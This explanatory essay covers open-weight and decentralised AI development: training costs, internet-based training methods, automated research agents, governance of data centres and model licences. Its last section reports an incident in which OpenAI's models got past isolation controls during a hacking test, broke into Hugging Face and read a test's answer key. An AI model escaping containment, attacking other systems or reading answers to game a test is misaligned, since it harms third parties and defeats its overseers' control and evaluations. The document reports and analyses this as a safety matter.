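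Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens. Its training and evaluation took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate covers one run of the best training recipe and excludes the research needed to find it.

Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, about the same as the much larger R1 had scored eleven months earlier. On graduate-level science, it scored 57.5%, compared with 67.3% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size, which had trained on about six times as many tokens.

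A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.7 trillion training tokens, that gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/450 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### What a non-profit can afford

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models have to be competitive, not just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Ai2 may find that harder now. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and GeekWire later counted at least ten former staff, including the core of the OLMo team, at Microsoft's Superintelligence group. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

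Money was part of the reason. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that they expected Ai2's main funder to favour applied uses of AI over open foundation models, though the funder said it was still developing its plans. Ai2 also leads a five-year, $152 million project backed by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. That is about $30 million a year. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2025 was about 3,000 times as much.

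Microsoft hired members of the OLMo team even though it had free access to everything the team had published. Published recipes evidently don't replace the experience of the people who wrote them. These hires may also have helped frontier development more than the OLMo models did.

Ai2's newest releases are small. *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, so even the largest is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Training the largest Olmicro model took about a week on 128 B300 chips, which would cost a little over $100,000 at $5 per chip-hour. It roughly matched SmolLM3, an open model of similar size, with less than half the training tokens. Ai2 designed the suite for studying how models learn, and published 1,707 copies saved during training. On 1 December, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced an open research agent with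 4 billion parameters.

The Marin project, led from Stanford, works in a similar way. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that on most days one person kept the project's 32-billion-parameter training run going, using Google's chips. In 2026 the team trained a 129-billion-parameter model that uses 16 billion parameters for each token. Before starting, it published a forecast of the model's final prediction error, and the finished model did slightly better (Liang, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, 2026). Reliable forecasts matter a lot to a group that can afford only one large training run.

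James Landay told Stanford HAI that universities should build leading systems themselves, because they can commit to work that takes longer than a product cycle and has no clear path to revenue. The quality of the science at Marin and OLMo supports his argument, but neither project has had close to the budget needed to train a frontier model.

### Prime Intellect's three models

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, hoped to get around the budget problem by pooling other people's computers. When it started, it promised that anyone could contribute "compute, capital, and code" and own a share of the resulting models, as Fortune (2024) reported.

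Prime Intellect's first large model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 chips at 14 scattered nodes. More than 800 nodes helped to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, but the training started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained.

The newest model, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, came out in November 2025 with more than 100 billion parameters. The company released the weights, training software, data and practice tasks. But it trained this model in one place and again started from somebody else's weights, this time Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air.

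Design for Online's *Prime Intellect*, a directory page that repeats Artificial Analysis' figures, lists a score of 76% for INTELLECT-3 on graduate-level science, about the same as OpenAI's o1 scored a year earlier. INTELLECT-3 solved only 9% of a set of hard tasks in a computer terminal. Its overall index score was 22, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This comparison is rough because the index changes over time.

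INTELLECT-3 almost certainly cost no more than a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. Before July 2026, Prime Intellect had raised little more than $20 million. That month it raised another $130 million from backers including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a company that rents out computing for AI. It now makes its money by helping customers train and run models. INTELLECT-1 remains its main example of a model trained from scratch across scattered machines.

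### How training over the internet works

In a data centre, many chips hold copies of the same model. Each chip uses its own share of the text to calculate how the weights should change, and the chips combine their results before taking the next step. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

The internet is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that a home connection uploading 60 megabits a second would need about eight days for each exchange of data in training a model as big as DeepSeek-V3. The training would require some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years.

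Developers of *decentralised training*, which uses machines in many places and often with many owners, solve most of this problem by exchanging updates less often and making each update smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Each round went like this:

1. Every participant started with the same weights and trained alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text.
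2. It compared its new weights with the old ones. The difference was its proposed update.
3. It divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded each of those to 2 bits.
4. It uploaded the result. All participants then averaged the accepted updates and applied the average to the shared model.

An uncompressed block takes up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. A compressed block holds 64 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so it takes up 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less. Since participants exchange updates only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent full updates at every step. A full update for the whole model would be 288 gigabytes and take more than ten hours to upload over the home connection. The compressed one is about 2 gigabytes and takes four or five minutes.

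Throwing away 63 of every 64 numbers would normally do a lot of damage. To limit it, each participant stores what it didn't send and adds 95% of that to its next update, so small but persistent changes still get sent, though late. Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.3 in every round, but only changes above 0.8 are sent. The accumulated change grows from 0.3 to 0.585 in the second round and 0.856 in the third, when the participant sends it.

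Anyone could join the Covenant run, so it also needed protection against cheats. A program tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one improved the model's predictions. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, a sign of copying. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no one could dominate the average. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinated and paid the participants.

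The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and did somewhat worse on three tests of common sense. Meta used nearly twice as many tokens, so training on scattered computers worked well. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far behind the frontier by 2026. The run was also less open to the public than it sounds, because Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips, a server far more expensive than most people can afford.

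Some methods suit smaller machines. The company Pluralis splits one model among many computers so none has to hold all of it, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on volunteers' computers. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute. In a method such as DeepSeek's GRPO, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a machine can do with a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the distributed machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights.

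### How far scattered training is from the frontier

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical barrier prevents decentralised training, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Epoch AI mostly agrees, but points out that training becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. Going from one participant to eight loses as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the computation of an ordinary one.

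The larger difficulty is getting enough chips. The figures below for INTELLECT-1 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, those for Marin's run come from Marin, and the rest come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Where it trained | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
| Olmicro 2.7B | One organisation's servers | 9 × 10²² | 5,900 times |
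| Marin 129B | One organisation's run | 1 × 10²³ | 5,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Olmo 3 32B | One cluster | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 450 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI's data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ | |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the newest closed models have probably moved further ahead.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that they would. The largest active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the capacity of a frontier data centre. On that network, a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 17 years.

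To judge how large such a network could become, Epoch AI looked at two earlier ones. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have supported a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI chips for a frontier run. But Bitcoin pays its participants, so a decentralised frontier model would probably need either a lot of income or investors willing to lose a fortune. OpenAI had the same problem as a non-profit. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks would not catch up with the frontier this decade, but that they could produce larger open models some distance behind it.

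### Open agents and automated research

An open project may also need fewer people if AI does part of the work. Agent software is widely available. For instance, OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and lets a model they choose use their files, browser and chat apps.

*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect's programming tool coordinated more than 2,000 agents to rewrite the tool's own code in Rust. The agents all ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and used over 200 billion tokens in two weeks. The new version is faster and uses less memory and processing power, but the agents improved the software around the model, not the model itself.

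In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, a small open program in which an AI agent repeatedly tries to improve how a model is trained. The agent changes the training code, runs a short training, checks the model's prediction error and decides what to try next. Karpathy tried it on nanochat, his open code for training small language models. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days, 20 of which produced real improvements. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, these improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

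Some critics told Karpathy that he had largely rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that large companies have used for years to search for better model designs. Fortune (2026) noted that AutoML mostly relies on random or evolutionary changes, while an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis. Some gains from one session failed to appear in the next, and adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, quotes Karpathy as calling such results "fragile". Running hundreds of experiments against the same test data also makes it likely that a few will succeed by luck.

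The loop works on other software too. Willison (2026) reported that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant to make the company's template program Liquid 53% faster, although programmers had been working on it since 2005.

An 11% saving on a model of GPT-2's quality falls far short of recursive self-improvement. Larger companies can run the same loop on far more chips, and fully open recipes could help them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses the recipes of Olmo 3, nanochat, Marin and Qwen3 as practice tasks in AI research. It runs each standard recipe three times to measure the average error and its random variation, as a baseline for judging changes. Any closed developer can build similar tasks from the same published material. This is one of the more plausible ways openness could speed up frontier development, though nobody has shown how large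 the effect is.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Toner's point that a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper applies to small open projects too. If the computation an ability requires falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 3ᵗ after *t* years. A thousandfold fall, about the gap between Grok 4 and Covenant-72B, then takes

*t* = ln 1,000 / ln 3 = 6.91 / 1.10 ≈ 6.3 years.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which differs between recent examples. Adlrocha compared the $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with about $48 for an equivalent model using nanochat, a 900-fold fall in seven years. Part of that fall came from cheaper computing, not better methods. According to labindex, an unofficial directory of AI laboratories, Olmo Hybrid was released in March 2026, about four months after Olmo 3, and reached the same quality with 35% fewer tokens.

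| Basis | Fall per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's design compared with K2's, about a year apart | 2.5 times | 7.5 years |
| Cost of a GPT-2-level model, 2019–2026 | 2.6 times | 7.2 years |
| The assumption above | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Olmo Hybrid compared with Olmo 3 | 3.6 times | 5.4 years |
| Methods improving twice as fast as assumed | 9 times | 3.1 years |

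The last row is hypothetical, but it is worth considering because METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly factor, from 3 to 9, and halves the waiting time.

Reaching Grok 4's level would probably take less than 6.3 years. Kimi K2.5 apparently matched Grok 4 with only about 12 times the computation of Covenant-72B, and methods that improved threefold a year would close that gap in 2.3 years. If decentralised runs also kept growing 20-fold a year as networks expanded, the combined gain would be 60-fold a year, enough to close a thousandfold gap in 1.7 years.

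Over the same 1.7 years, though, frontier developers would gain the same better methods, and their training runs would also be much larger if they kept growing fivefold a year. Together, the better methods and larger runs would be worth about a hundred times more computation. Small open projects can therefore reach a given level of ability fairly soon without ever getting close to the leaders. Reaching that level matters more for misuse, such as breaking into poorly protected computers, than for who first automates AI research.

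### Would scattered training escape limits on data centres?

Two points of control remain after a model's weights are released, the supply of chips and the training run, and decentralised training could weaken both. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres appeal to governments as a means of control because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. If thousands of people in different countries trained a model together, governments would have no single site to inspect or owner to order to stop.

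For now, a good reply is that distributed runs are still far from the frontier. A rule that covers only large data centres would still cover every run that could produce the most capable model, because those runs need more chips than any scattered network has gathered. The Covenant run also had two weak points. Its participants needed advanced chips, whose sale governments can restrict, and they exchanged updates through storage provided by one American company, Cloudflare. A determined group could change its storage provider more easily than it could replace the chips.

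The reply becomes weaker as the cost of each ability falls. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised projects set a lower limit on the size of model that rules for data centres can control. Below that size, people could train a model regardless of the rules, and models of that size become more capable every year.

Large companies could also spread out their training, using far more chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets out how a developer could divide a run using 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations, among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run could stay under a limit on the size of any one site, so an agreed slowdown would have to count a developer's total computation. But each site would still be an enormous building with a known owner and its own power supply, much easier to find than a few hundred rented servers.

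## Four licences compared: Llama, OpenRAIL, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Small developers often start from another developer's weights. Prime Intellect could build INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air because Z.ai had released it under the permissive MIT licence. Some developers have since set stricter terms for their best models. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that many Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's R1 release in adopting MIT or similar terms in 2025, but that the leading ones were adding restrictions in 2026.

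Some of these restrictions forbid harmful uses, while others keep out competitors or make large companies pay. Whether any of them affects the spread of dangerous AI depends on who has to obey them.

### Llama: a leak, then a licence for almost everyone

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 for research only, sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists commercial use of that model as forbidden. About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began to share them over BitTorrent, a system for copying files directly between users' computers. At Meta's request, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a program that downloaded the weights, but this did not affect the copies people already had.

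The licence still mattered to people who wanted to respect it. The academic team that built Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and Llama's. Users were supposed to get Llama's weights from Meta and add the differences, but anyone with the leaked files could add them too.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a "community licence" that let most companies sell products based on the model without paying. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals, and Meta kept it in later versions. The limit applies only to user numbers before the release, so a company that passes 700 million afterwards keeps its rights.

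Meta also prohibited people from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Of all the terms discussed here, this one came closest to restricting AI research itself, but Meta later dropped it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek built its largest distilled model on Llama 3.3, which had the same naming rule, and called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. That name does not begin with "Llama", but Meta does not seem to have objected publicly.

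Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which is separate from the licence, forbids using the model for malware, weapons, military work, spying or the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids deliberately removing the model's safety measures, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing requests is in breach. Meta can then end the licence, which requires the user to delete the model, but Meta has no way to check that they have done so.

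In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known apparent breach of Llama's ban on military use. Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's main research academy, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but the ban had not stopped the researchers. A few days later, Meta announced an exemption for American defence agencies and their contractors.

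Meta has since changed its policy twice. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. In August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. In an accompanying essay, described in Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

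Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. It chose stricter terms for the much larger Muse Spark Open, released in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Other developers presumably need a separate arrangement.

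### OpenRAIL: restrictions that pass to every later version

OpenRAIL is a family of "open responsible AI licences". Researchers developed them around 2022, and Stability AI used one for Stable Diffusion. These licences allow anyone to use, modify and sell a model, but forbid certain uses. For Stable Diffusion, the forbidden uses included harassing people, discriminating against them, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

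The restrictions are supposed to follow the model wherever it goes:

1. A developer publishes a model with the list attached.
2. A second developer fine-tunes it and publishes the result. This developer may choose the terms for its own changes, but has to include the original restrictions.
3. A website offers the modified model to the public. Its terms of use must contain the same restrictions.

Stable Diffusion's licence also treats a separate model as a derivative if somebody trained it on Stable Diffusion's outputs to behave similarly. Its restrictions are therefore meant to apply to distilled models too, whereas Meta's current terms address distillation only with a naming rule. OpenRAIL resembles copyleft in extending its terms to derivatives, but it passes on prohibitions and doesn't require anyone to publish code or weights.

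The Conversation's *AI*, written when Llama 2 was Meta's latest model, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 35,000 models under OpenRAIL licences and over 81,000 under permissive ones. It compared licence enforcement to the fight against music piracy, in which copyright owners send warning letters and sometimes go to court. It said these measures discourage piracy without stopping it.

The comparison is a little generous. Record companies had a lot of money at stake and could see which songs people were sharing. The developer of a free model has much less to gain from a lawsuit and usually can't see how people use the model. There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking an OpenRAIL restriction.

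The article also suggested that such a licence could have helped deepfake developers forbid abuse of their technology. Stable Diffusion came with one from the start, and people still used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Stability AI reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but it had no technical way to control a copy on someone's own computer.

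### Kimi K3: a share of the hosts' revenue

Moonshot AI began with much lighter terms. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) added one condition to the usual MIT text. A company had to display "Kimi K2" in any product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

For K3, Moonshot AI kept the display rule and added another for companies that sell access to AI models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Willison credited Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not open source.

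The clause applies to businesses that give customers real control over a model's inputs, settings or training data, for instance through an API. It does not cover companies that build a model into a product with its own purpose. A programming tool like Cursor's could therefore probably use K3 without an agreement, although it would have to display the name if it earned enough.

The $20 million figure counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from K3. Amazon sells access to many AI models, so it would need an agreement even to put K3 into a shopping assistant. It could use K3 internally without one, as long as neither the model nor its outputs reached anyone outside the company. It is unclear whether this exception would cover a program that Amazon's engineers wrote with K3 and Amazon then sold.

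The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every company that sells access to models exceeds it. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found more than ten companies offering K3 and noted that crossing the threshold starts a negotiation but doesn't commit a host to a fixed percentage.

Moonshot has asked its largest potential hosts, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were then at an early stage. Outlook Business said the unsettled questions included what data Moonshot would receive and how anyone would audit the number of tokens sold.

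Suppose a host sells 10 trillion input tokens and 1 trillion output tokens in a year at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15 per million. It would earn $30 million from input and $15 million from output. At 30%, Moonshot would receive $13.5 million of the $45 million without running any chips itself. Meta similarly received part of the revenue of some companies that hosted Llama, as court papers in a copyright case showed in 2025.

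This income also affects the speed of AI development. A developer that gives its weights away usually loses sales to hosts that had no training costs. If Moonshot can recover some of that money, it can afford a larger next model, which would probably shorten the lag. But hosts that pay 30% to Moonshot can't cut their prices as easily. Wallstreetcn noticed that most of them charged close to Moonshot's own price, though their costs must differ, and found no evidence that Moonshot had required this. At higher prices, K3 would put less pressure on closed companies' profits than R1 did.

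### GLM-5.3: a security review for the largest hosts

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026 under its own licence instead of the MIT licence it used for earlier models. Most of the wording still follows MIT, but a new clause, which Brand and Lambert quote, says that some companies must pass Z.ai's security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. It applies to companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months.

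This threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. It affects companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not smaller specialist hosts unless a company that large owns them. Brand and Lambert noted that the licence does not define "affiliates", which could make it unclear whether a particular company is covered. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines.

Z.ai can decide the scope and method of the review, as long as it does so reasonably. It might ask how a host detects criminals among its customers, which would make sense given GLM-5.3's hacking ability. But the clause doesn't require Z.ai to ask that, and a company could also use such a review to delay a competitor.

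Z.ai left the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence. The Italian technology company Noze (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counted 441,348 downloads of Flash by 2 September, compared with 94,403 of the full model. By then, programmers had also published many modified copies of the full model, including one set of compressed versions with 74,544 downloads. Z.ai could write a stricter licence for its next model, but would have great difficulty imposing it on all of these copies.

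Z.ai and Meta both keep their most permissive terms for smaller models. Alibaba also released its largest Qwen model under a custom licence. This suggests that a model's commercial value strongly affects how strict its licence is, since a company loses little by giving away a model that few customers would pay for.

### How the terms affect four users

The table shows how each licence's standard terms apply to four users. The OpenRAIL column uses Stable Diffusion's licence. The hosting firm sells access to models through an API.

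| User | Llama 4 | OpenRAIL | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Free, within the use policy | Free, within the list of restrictions | Free | Free |
| Hosting firm with $50 million in revenue | Free; must show "Built with Llama" and pass on the terms | Free; must put the restrictions in its customers' terms | Needs an agreement with Moonshot | Free |
| Cloud giant | Needs Meta's permission if it had over 700 million monthly users just before the release | Same as the smaller host | Needs an agreement; Moonshot has sought up to 30% | Must pass Z.ai's security review |
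| Criminal | Forbidden, but can run a copy | Forbidden, but can run a copy | In breach by breaking the law, but can run a copy | Already breaking the law; can run a copy |

The hobbyist's rights depend partly on where they live. Meta gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models it released are multimodal, so a hobbyist in Paris has no licence to download either. They may still use a product that somebody else built with one.

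The terms have the most effect on large cloud companies, which have contracts, auditors and a lot of money to lose in court, and the least on criminals, who already accept the risk of prison. A licence can still restrain a business that is careless but wants to stay legal. For example, a recruitment company might drop a plan to rank applicants with a model if its lawyers found a clause against discrimination.

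### Who can sue, and for what

No leading judgment has settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Weights are numbers that a program adjusts automatically, so they may have no human author, though a developer could reply that its staff chose the data and the training settings. The Supreme Court decided in 1991 that effort and expense are not enough by themselves, when it refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. The code that comes with a model is much more clearly protected, though other programmers can write their own.

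Whether copyright protects model weights affects whom a developer can sue. Suppose Anna accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama 4 and gives Ben a copy without the licence. If copyright protects the weights, Ben needs Meta's permission to copy them, whether or not he has agreed to anything. If it doesn't, Meta has to rely mainly on contract law. It has a good claim against Anna, but to win against Ben it must persuade a court that he also accepted the terms.

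Meta tries to cover both possibilities. It licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama 4, whatever those turn out to be, and states that anyone who uses the model agrees to the terms. A court might not accept that Ben had agreed if he had never seen that statement. Trade-secret law can protect private weights from thieves, but it is little help after a developer has published them.

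In general, only the company that granted a licence can enforce it. If a criminal uses Llama to steal a hospital's records, the hospital normally can't sue over the breach of Meta's licence. The hospital and prosecutors can instead rely on the ordinary law against hacking, which doesn't depend on the licence.

Commercial terms are also easier to enforce than ethical ones. If a large host sold K3 without an agreement, Moonshot could find the offer on the host's website and point to the revenue share it had lost. It would be much harder for Stability AI to discover that someone had misused an image generator at home, and even harder to prove a financial loss.

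### Licences across borders

Meta requires disputes over Llama 4 to go to California courts. If Meta won a case there against a Chinese research institute, it might be unable to collect money or stop the work. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce one against the army. Moonshot's licence for K3 does not specify which country's law applies, so a court would first have to decide that.

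But Moonshot's commercial terms may give the American government more power over K3. Under a plain MIT licence, an American host can download the weights without dealing with the developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid this, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract is much more clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department has rules for blocking technology transactions with companies from rival countries, and the Treasury can bar Americans from doing business with companies on its sanctions list.

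Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to Outlook Business. By asking for money, Moonshot has therefore recreated a control point that the release of the weights had largely removed. This control is limited, because an American company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no contract, and hosts in other countries could carry on. The US government holds it and may use it for trade policy as readily as for safety.

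### Would copyleft slow development?

Unlike the permissive terms that Altman originally promised for OpenAI, the GPL, a copyleft licence, would require a company that improved public work to share its source code whenever it distributed the improved version. This might seem to stop a careless company from improving the work in secret and pulling ahead.

However, the GPL lets people keep a modified program private. A company could improve a copyleft model, use it for its own AI research and publish nothing. Selling answers through a website does not count as distribution, because the customer never receives the program. A related licence, the AGPL, closes this second gap by requiring a company that changes a program to offer the source code to people who use it over a network.

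Applying either licence to AI also requires deciding what counts as a model's source code. If only the weights count, others can modify the model but can't retrace how its developer made it. If the training data count too, many developers could not comply, because they have no right to republish much of the text they used.

Suppose Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under AGPL-like terms that covered weights. Cursor would have had to give its users the weights of Composer 2, including any improvements from its own training. Other developers could then have built on them, which would have shortened the lag. Or Cursor might have chosen a base model with easier terms, since commercial software companies often avoid copyleft. Kimi would then have had fewer users, but Cursor's research would probably have continued at much the same pace.

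Copyleft therefore tends to spread development, at least among people who accept its terms. It could reduce secrecy between competing companies, which might help outsiders find faults. It offers very little protection against misuse, because a criminal has no customers who are owed the source. Publishing every improvement also gives criminals better models to copy.

### Large hosts and private copies

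The best argument for licences is that most people can't run the largest models themselves. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run K3 on their own equipment. If nearly everyone reaches a model through a host, its developer can make demands of a few dozen companies instead of millions of users. The developer could require hosts to keep logs, block dangerous requests and ban people who keep trying. A host that refused would risk being sued and losing access to future models.

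Neither Chinese licence quite does this. Moonshot's threshold is low enough to cover nearly every host, but its public terms contain no safety requirements beyond obeying the law, and the reported talks concern money, data and audits. Z.ai requires a security review, but only from very large companies that already have big security departments. A criminal looking for a host that asks few questions would more likely try a small one, which Z.ai's clause exempts. Z.ai's review would be more useful with a threshold like Moonshot's, provided Z.ai had the staff to do it and foreign hosts trusted a Chinese company to inspect them.

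Even with a well-designed licence, a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If hosts with strict rules handle 95% of a model's use, most people who want to avoid those rules will be among the other 5%, so far more than 5% of harmful use could escape supervision.

Users also need hosts less than they used to. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, a computer that reads 1.2 terabytes a second needs about 0.035 seconds per token, so a 20,000-token answer would take roughly 12 minutes. K3 would take more than a day to produce an answer of that length if a home computer had to read the model from disk. The owner of the two Apple computers must still accept Meta's licence,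 but there is no host to notice if they break it.

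## GLM-5.3 and the Hugging Face break-in: attackers and defenders with open models

A model that runs privately, with no host monitoring its use, can help a hacker's victim as well as the hacker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their model weights, used such a model to investigate a break-in by AI agents running on a company's closed models. A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model much better at hacking than its predecessor, and promoted it as a tool for defenders.

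### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident. They then broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they reached the production database and read the answer key to ExploitGym, a hacking test. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) described it as one of the first real attacks that AI agents carried out by themselves.

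After Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face did not name the closed models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

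The attack shows that closed weights do not ensure containment. OpenAI held the weights, decided who could use its models and could switch them off, yet the models still attacked another company. This control only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. It was more useful afterwards, when OpenAI could tighten the isolation and monitoring of all its research models.

The investigation shows that defenders can need open models. Companies with closed models could solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. But a company that discovers a break-in at the weekend may not have registered. Advance approval also would not have addressed Hugging Face's other reason for using its own machines, which was to keep the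 logs, and the stolen passwords and keys they referred to, in-house.

Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had an interest in telling this story, but its conclusion was fairly modest. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it.

### GLM-5.3's release, step by step

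Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Z.ai could still refuse a partner, record what partners did, change the model or cancel the release.

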